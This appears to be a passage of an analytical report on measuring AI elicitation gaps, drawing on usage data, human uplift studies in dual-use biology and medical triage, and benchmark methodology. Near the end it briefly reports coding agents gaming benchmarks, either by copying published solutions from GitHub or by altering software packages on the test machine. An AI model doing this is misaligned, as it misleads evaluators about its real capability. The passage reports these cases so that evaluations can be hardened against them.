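| Hard task, older model | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2 points |
| Hard task, newer model | 12% | 50% | 38 points |

The benefit of configuration stays the same throughout this example. On the easy task, the gap between default and configured use closes because the newer model almost always succeeds even without configuration. On the hard task, the gap opens because the newer model can now succeed, but mostly for people who configure it. A researcher who kept testing only the easy task would wrongly conclude that expertise no longer mattered.

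The benefit of configuration shrinks when a developer turns a technique into a default, and it can grow when a new tool gives experts more options.

People also use the tools for different work as the tools improve. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace.

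### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's data on companies is the strongest evidence that the gap is widening. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that firms at the 95th percentile generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from 2 times in April 2025. Extra messages explained only 36% of the difference. *Enterprise signals* later compared the top tenth of firms with the middle tenth and put the ratio at 8.3 in June 2026, up from 2.6 in January. Because the two reports define leading firms differently, their figures don't form a single trend.

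The later edition also re-ranks firms each month by tokens per active user, then compares them on the same measure. The top tenth is therefore ahead by definition, and it may include different firms in June than in January.

Agents probably account for much of the recent jump. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that the tokens generated for ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. Chat still produced the overwhelming majority of tokens during that period. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined total for Codex and ChatGPT. An agent that reads files and runs programs for an hour produces far more text than a chat, so the ratio of 8.3 may largely reflect which firms had started using agents.

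Configured use was more common at the leading firms. In a typical week, 19% of their active users used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms, and 21% used plugins, compared with 9%. But a firm that generates eight times as many tokens doesn't necessarily get eight times the benefit. Chatterji and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, also found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff, so heavy use is not a reliable sign of expertise.

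Osborne warns that a growing overhang could let a few countries pull ahead in ways that others would find hard to reverse. *Learning curves* raises a similar possibility for individuals, since early adopters' advantages could compound if people gain skill through use. Hicke and Tomlinson found little improvement in individual users, which weakens that argument but also makes it less likely that people who are behind will catch up through practice alone.

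In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Success rates rose in both groups over seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same. The comparison covers only people who had already chosen to use a coding agent, so it can't show whether the gap between them and people who hadn't was growing.

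Claude use has become less concentrated among American states but more concentrated among countries. Anthropic found that the top five states' share of use, adjusted for population, fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. The top 20 countries' share rose from 45% to 48% between Anthropic's previous report and its March 2026 report. These figures don't measure how well people use Claude.

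The gap in token use between leading firms and others can grow while the gap in success stays the same. Leading firms may be using their extra tokens for harder work that others don't attempt, or for long agent runs that add little, and OpenAI's figures can't show which.

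## What happens when people work with the model

Uplift studies measure whether people get better results with a model than without one, which token counts and usage logs can't show. Researchers can also run the model alone on the same tasks to see how much people improve or worsen its results. Of three uplift studies published in February 2026, two included results for models working alone. In both, people using a model often scored lower than the model did by itself.

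### Novices on biology problems

The largest gains appeared in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. People with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on dual-use biology problems entirely on computers ("in silico").

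The study used eight sets of tasks and two groups of novices. Ten people, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between questions where they could use language models and questions where they had only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and long design tasks, usually one each, under one of the same two conditions. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

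Participants with access to models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. All participants recorded a best guess every half-hour. On most task sets, the guesses of people with models improved as they worked, while those of people without models hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. If p₀ is accuracy without models and p₁ is accuracy with them, then

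Odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times the starting level. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two accuracies only when both are low. From a starting point of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to a final accuracy between 12% and 27% when starting from 5%. The uplift is large even at the low end of that range, but most answers were still wrong.

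The results for individual task sets show how much depends on the comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task set | Novices with models | Comparison | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.277 | Novices with internet only | 0.051 |
| | | Experts without models | 0.222 |
| Work with human pathogens | 0.413 | Novices with internet only | 0.104 |
| | | Experts without models | 0.310 |
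| | | Models alone, average | 0.411 |
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | Experts without models | 0.325 |
| | | Model alone | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | Model alone | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | Models alone, average | 0.107 |
| | | Best model alone | 0.211 |
| Long virology design task | 0.534 | Novices with internet only | 0.582 |

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 on the multiple-choice sets among those four. The same ten people produced the results for six of the eight task sets, so the study covers many questions but few such novices.

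The long design task was the only set on which models made no significant difference. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so they had to read it but not find it, and the models didn't receive that paper. Part of the participants' instructions was also missing by accident. The result is weak evidence that models are useless for such work.

### Doing worse than the model alone

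On the molecular biology questions, novices with models scored about half as much as a model working alone. The researchers used zero-shot prompting, giving the model each question without solved examples and scoring its answer, which is close to default use. The novices had more time, several models, web search and the chance to ask follow-up questions, but they scored lower than they would have by copying the model's first answer.

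The scoring helps to explain this. Each of these questions listed four to ten statements, and a correct answer had to include all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a model classified every statement correctly and the participant changed one classification, the whole answer was wrong.

Replacing a model's answer helps only if the replacement is right more often than the answer it replaces. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A novice replaces 40 of its answers but can't tell the good ones from the bad, so 20 of those 40 were right. If the novice's own answers are right 5% of the time, the 40 replacements contain two correct answers, and the total falls from 50 to 32. To gain anything, the novice would have to be so good at spotting errors that fewer than one in 20 of the replaced answers had been right. An expert who can answer a third of the questions unaided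 has much more room for mistaken suspicion. (Real participants would lose less than this hypothetical novice, because they could take a replacement from another model.)

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, but they don't describe the participants as passive. In notes written after the tasks, 83.1% mentioned checking a model's output at least once, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to believe. The link between deference and success may be partly due to differences between questions. People probably defer more readily when several models agree, and models are more likely to agree on questions they can answer.

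Some of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the comparison. The figures for models alone on molecular biology and LAB-Bench appear to be those of the best model on each set, which a participant could not have identified in advance. On the questions about human pathogens, where the comparison is with the average model, novices did as well as the models, but that is still a poor result for up to an hour and a half of work per question.

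Humanity's Last Exam looks like an exception, since novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a human contributes more on open-ended problems, but the evidence is thin. A few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Only 18 questions remained, with one participant assigned to each. The novices' score of 0.278 equals five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's 0.211 equals about four.

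The suggestion is consistent with other research. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which working with AI tended to lower performance on decision tasks and raise it on open-ended ones. A multiple-choice question is a very pure decision task, because the model can produce a complete answer and the person can only accept or change it. In an open-ended task such as drafting a report, the person can add facts and preferences that the model lacked.

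### What the safeguards figure measures

Participants with models wrote notes after their tasks. A language model then read the notes and marked any participant who described a struggle with refusals or safety filters. It marked 10.4%, and the study counted the other 89.6% as having "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards.

These people gave no sign of difficulty, but some of them may never have typed anything that a safeguard would block, since many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory practice. The suggested topics for the notes also didn't include safeguards, although one was examples of a model being unhelpful or frustrating.

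The marking was unreliable too. The same procedure recorded refusals by a model for 24.7% of participants who had models and 22.1% of those who had none. The published percentages are also possible with a total of 77 people but not with any total up to 57, the number in the study, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

Safeguards clearly interfered in one part of the study. When the researchers ran four models alone on the long design task, two refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero on each refusal. The notes support the claim that safeguards seldom troubled these participants on these tasks, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations, because nobody measured what participants would have achieved without safeguards.

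### Where a right answer gets lost

A low final score doesn't show whether the model failed to give the right answer or the person failed to use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) kept the conversations from their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, so they could tell the two failures apart.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home has to decide whether to get medical help. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might name. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

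| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, performance fell by about 26 percentage points before the model produced anything useful, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

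Missing information accounts for much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

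The second loss comes mostly from participants' judgement. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so their selection added very little. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

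Participants with models also did worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group without them, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all their choices were correct, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone.

The biology novices, by contrast, gained a lot from their models. They started from a much lower baseline, since almost nobody can guess the answer to a virology question, while most adults know something about headaches and can look up symptoms. The biology questions were also complete text that participants could give directly to a model. The medical participants had a written scenario too, but the task invited them to describe it in their own words, as a patient would. The medical participants also used older models, and for minutes rather than hours.

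The medical trial is limited because its participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. But real patients have no doctor-written summary to work from, so the 94.9% for the models alone is higher than anyone should expect from a model that has to find out the symptoms by asking.

### When deference is a mistake

Users can also make a model's answer worse before they decide whether to accept it, because everything they type, including a wrong guess, becomes part of the context. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In its preliminary results, people whose first attempts were worse received worse advice, apparently because the model built on their reasoning instead of correcting it.

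After people were taught about AI and prompting, the model copied their mistakes directly less often, though errors still carried over into its advice. A user could also ask for the model's view before stating their own. This would keep the first answer independent of the user's view, but it would not help a patient who leaves out a symptom.

Simply accepting the model's answers to the molecular biology questions would have raised people's scores, but they would still have been wrong about half the time, without knowing which answers were wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When biology novices with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for novices without models. For medical advice or a laboratory procedure, one serious error can matter more than a better average score.

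Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that research on language models should treat overreliance as a central problem. A user who defers to the model does only as well as the model does on that question. Somebody already knows the answers to benchmark questions, but outside a test, nobody tells the user afterwards that they should have overruled the model.

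Some evidence also favours intervening. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, reports that people tended to get better results on consequential work when they adapted, criticised and questioned the output. This is a correlation, and more capable people may be more inclined to question what they read.

The two findings are compatible if the people differ in what they know. Someone revising a contract for her own business knows what she wants from it and can recognise a clause that doesn't fit, but a film graduate choosing between explanations for a failed virology experiment has little basis for judging them. The higher success rate of Claude Code users who understood their task is consistent with this. Questioning a model helps when the user has information or a test that the model lacks. Otherwise, it is likely to replace a fairly good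 guess with a worse one.

People can check a model's answer without overruling it. In one of the biology notes, a participant described how Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether a step could use water. The participant then looked for outside sources to settle the point. Using conflicts between models to decide where to spend time is more realistic for a novice than judging each answer on its merits.

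### From the screen to the laboratory

Most practical work takes more than an answer on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. Their research organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

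Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and separate materials for each task. The first task was handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing the virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

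The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran without their safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models, but mostly uncertain.

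| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Success with models relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | | | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | | | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | | | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, but it makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times unlikely.

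People with models also tended to get further when they didn't finish. The researchers divided the four main tasks (all but the liquid handling) into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, within the period the researchers analysed. Partial progress matters for interpreting the main result, because someone who has completed most of the steps might finish with a few more weeks.

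### What nine successes can't settle

With only nine successes in total, the main comparison is weak evidence in either direction. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's. The interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because far fewer succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the large improvement they had assumed than against a smaller but still useful one.

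The trial also can't show what a more skilled user of the models would have done. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the study. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, heavier use had no detectable link with success. An increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with either a strong link or none. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

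The researchers could count image uploads in the OpenAI and Google products, and about 40% of the model group never uploaded an image there. A photograph of cells under a microscope would often give a model more information than a beginner's description, but uploading more images didn't predict success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may have needed more than four hours of training to use the models well, and that novices who were more proficient with the models might achieve more.

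The obvious explanation for the small benefit is tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure helped more than reading about it.

The pattern across tasks fits this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, but more than half the control group managed it, and the models seem to have helped most there. Molecular cloning went badly in both groups. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, but the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that manual skill would not have fixed. The model group submitted its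 first requests for materials sooner than the control group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

A better model or a tool for analysing sequences could also prevent wrong advice of this kind, but users would still lack practice at the bench. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. However, their participants worked in a stocked laboratory on separate, simplified tasks. Somebody working alone would have to obtain the equipment and join the steps together, so the trial doesn't show that its successful participants could have carried out a whole project.

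### Tests that flatter the model

The remaining explanation is that the model's own score was a poor measure of how much it could help people. Experts write most biology benchmarks, in technical language that already identifies the important features of the problem, and multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and put them into a question.

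Bean and colleagues checked whether a standard test would have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of roughly 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores had almost no relation to how well people did with the models, so no fixed adjustment to the exam scores would have predicted people's results.

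Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient and talked to the models under test. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A language model playing a patient apparently doesn't leave out the symptoms that a person would, so this kind of test can miss the failure it is supposed to detect.

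Trials with real people avoid these problems but take much longer. In the eight-week laboratory trial, participants could switch to GPT-5 from day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 from day 35, so the researchers were testing something slightly different by the end.

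## Measuring the gap

The two scores that make up the elicitation gap have to come from the same tasks and the same version of the model. If S(B) is the score after elicitation with a stated budget B, and S₀ is the score in default use, then

Elicitation gap = S(B) − S₀

The budget has two parts. The first covers finding a configuration, including people's working hours, the prompts they try and any fine-tuning. The second limits the tokens, attempts, time or money the model can use on each task afterwards. A harness can take a month to build but add almost nothing to the cost of running each task. Making ten attempts at every task needs no engineering but multiplies the running cost by ten.

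The gap can change with the budget B, so a figure reported without a budget is incomplete. *Mind the Cap* (2026) compares reasoning in German, Thai or Swahili with translating first, and writes the gap between the two strategies as a function of the token limit. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in English, so an equal limit leaves less room for reasoning in those languages. If a slightly higher limit would still produce more correct answers, part of the measured gap is due to the limit.

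### Points, ratios and odds

The gap between the same two scores can look large or small, depending on the scale. In each row of this hypothetical table, elicitation adds eight percentage points.

| Default | After elicitation | Ratio of success rates | Fall in failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 8% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 58% | 1.2 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.1 | 80% | 5.4 |

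For someone with a hundred tasks, the gap in percentage points is the number of extra tasks that will get done. The ratio of success rates matters more when successes are rare and one is enough, and the fall in failures matters to someone who needs reliability. Odds ratios treat both ends of the scale alike, which is why *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logarithm of the odds instead of raw scores. But readers easily mistake an odds ratio, such as the 4.16 in the biology novice study, for a ratio of success rates. Publishing both raw scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

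### Which default

The default score needs as much description as the elicited one. Suppose a model scores 60% after elicitation, 45% in a paid chat product and 30% through a developer interface with no system prompt. The gap is then 15 points for a subscriber and 30 for a programmer, and both figures are correct.

The same model can differ between providers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that providers may serve a model with a shorter context or with its weights stored less precisely. It advises evaluators to record the provider and compare early results with published ones.

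A well-known public harness gives a third point of reference, which helps separate the benefit of any working harness from that of a particularly good one. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that developers should show that their own harness is at least as good as an established one, and notes that OpenAI reported results for o1 in a public harness called Agentless.

### Compute-equivalent gain

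None of these scales makes different benchmarks comparable. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may represent very different improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Calculating this "compute-equivalent gain" takes four steps.

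1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The calculation assumes that developers train each model as efficiently as possible. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

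| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

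Most of the surveyed techniques had a ratio above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, the ratio leaves out running costs. A developer pays for training once, but generating the hundred candidate answers costs money every time a user asks a question.

The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical data and then taking the most common of many answers gave an estimated gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, but only "over 6" on two broader science benchmarks. Extra training tends to help with many tasks at once, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

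These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, before step-by-step reasoning became a default. The third step is also difficult to apply to the most capable models, because no larger model exists to compare them with and an evaluator has to extrapolate. If the improved model scores nearly 100% on a benchmark, that benchmark can't show how much compute it would have taken to match that model.

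### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs elicitation experiments on models that may pose serious risks. Its teams had used inconsistent methods, which made results hard to compare or reuse. In July 2025 it summarised a new checklist in a post, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The post groups the advice under scientific rigour, sharing knowledge within the organisation, and craft. A tester would need it in roughly this order:

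1. Establish an appropriate baseline.
2. Choose a specific type of analysis.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Elicit. The tester finds and fixes egregious failures, checks that the model uses its tools properly, and works through the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.
5. Keep test data from leaking into the tuning, and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing.
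6. Report the results in a standard format, including techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms, so two teams could follow the checklist and still elicit different amounts.

For the fifth step, the International Network recommends three separate sets of tasks. An evaluator uses two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks to tune the configuration, and the remaining 20–30% for one final test. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

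Those percentages can leave too few tasks for the final test. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and holds back 50. The default configuration solves 14 of the 50 and the tuned one solves 21, a gap of 14 points. Because both configurations attempted the same tasks, the uncertainty in the gap depends on the tasks where their results differ. If the tuned configuration solved 11 tasks that the default failed, and failed four that the default solved, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 29 points. With 150 test tasks and the same proportions, it would run from about 6 to 22 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. With only 200 tasks, an evaluator might do better to tune on 45 and test on 150.

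Evaluators can also commit to their methods before they see results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI describes drafting its analysis and the form of its report before it starts work on a new model. It registers the elicitation procedure in advance but not the final prompts, which testers can only find by experimenting. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a similar protocol that lets evaluators change their plans as long as they document and justify each change. They compare AI developers to drug companies, which had an incentive to hide unfavourable trials until regulators required them to register their methods in advance. An AI developer could likewise report only the benchmarks or comparisons that make its model look good.

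### Mistaking luck for elicitation

Separate test tasks are necessary because searching for the best configuration also selects for luck. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries every prompt on 50 tasks. The average prompt will solve 15 tasks, but individual scores will vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 12 points. The best prompt will therefore score about 42%. If the default prompt also has a true success rate of 30%, the evaluator will seem to have found an elicitation gap of 12 points even though no prompt is better than any other. On new tasks, the winning prompt's expected score falls back to 30%.

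The size of this false gain depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries and how many tasks each one gets.

| Prompts tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |

These figures assume that each result is independent. In practice, most prompts will succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones, so their scores will differ less and the false gain will be smaller. Real prompts also vary in quality, so the winner's lead usually comes partly from being better and partly from luck. A fresh set of tasks shows how much of the gain was real, as long as the evaluator uses it only once. If the evaluator dislikes the score and goes back to tuning, the fresh set becomes part of the tuning data.

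The same bias arises when an evaluator chooses between harnesses, reasoning settings or stopping points, so the number of configurations tried, including the discarded ones, belongs in the reported result.

### Varying the model and the harness together

A gap measured on one model may not apply to another. Researchers can check this by running several models in several harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to divide the variation in the scores between the model, the harness, the interaction of the two, and differences between repeated runs. An interaction means that a harness helps some models more than others, as in this hypothetical case:

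| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Model B | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

On average, Harness 2 is better by only 2.5 points. If repeated runs always gave the same scores, the harness alone would account for 9% of the variation, the model for 9% and the interaction for 82%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss that changing the harness reverses the ranking of the models. *MedicalHarness* avoids this by counting the interaction as part of the harness's share.

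Published measurements of these effects vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. In contrast, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that changing the harness affected the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy on coding tasks.

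*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark. For models that appeared with more than one harness, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. For harnesses that appeared with more than one model, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. Some of this is ordinary variation, since repeat entries with the same named harness and model had a median range of 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three such entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks, so the harness had probably changed between them.

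Those teams chose their own models and put different amounts of work into their entries, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the harness. The paper also fits a formula that adds a harness effect to a model effect. The formula explains 98.9% of the variation, but it uses 16 adjustable numbers to describe 20 scores, so the close fit isn't good evidence that interactions between harness and model are unimportant.

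Testing every model in every harness keeps the comparison from being biased by who chose which combination, but small samples can still make the results unreliable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score dropped by 26.7 points when the harness changed, but each combination had only 15 tasks, attempted once each, so the drop amounts to four tasks. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was three times as large under one harness as under another, but this was a gap of three tasks instead of one. The finding that one harness was the worst for all three models is somewhat more reliable.

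Hardy and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. They estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking would stay the same under new but similar conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. These leaderboards are therefore much more reliable for choosing between finished products than for judging which model is better.

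More tasks wouldn't solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can't exceed

V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(interaction) ÷ n]

V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(interaction) is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the reliability can reach at most 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the harnesses available, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability by at most about 0.10. Nine of their benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates of the interaction are imprecise.

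The large harness effect on ARC-AGI-3 and the small one in METR's comparison can both be right, because replacing a faulty harness helps far more than replacing one that works. Dan and colleagues' benchmark also leaves little room for improvement, since the systems in its main results table scored between 87% and 99%.

### Other ways to get the gap wrong

Cheating can create a gap because a configured model has more opportunities to cheat. For example, an agent with a command line and internet access can download answers, which a chat model with no tools can't do. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-Bench Pro. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these. The other 114 are nearly 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so an evaluator comparing this agent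 with a model that had no internet access could have mistaken up to 16 percentage points of copying for an improvement from the harness.

With the internet blocked, some agents that couldn't fetch a solution altered the software packages on the test machine instead. Dan and colleagues now take only the agent's code changes, apply them to a clean copy of the project and run the tests there.

A technique can also fit the quirks of one benchmark. In a task from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the instructions led two agents to report a program's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of them because the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on such tasks may teach the model what the tests require without improving its programming. Held-out tasks from the same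 benchmark won't reveal this if they share its quirks, so the evaluator also needs tasks from another source.

Test answers can also leak through the configuration. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a report that the official example-based agent for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the paper, loads demonstrations that overlap with the test set. The reported overlap was in airline tasks, while the paper's own experiment used retail tasks.

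When two configurations use different numbers of tokens, it is hard to tell what caused a gain. If a new harness uses ten times as many tokens as the default, the fairest test adds a third group, in which the default configuration makes ten attempts and the same checker picks the answer. The formula for repeated attempts shows how much the extra attempts alone can help. Comparing the default with the third group shows the gain from using more tokens, and comparing the third group with the new harness shows the gain from the harness's design. Both comparisons are useful, but only the second supports a claim that the harness uses tokens more effectively.

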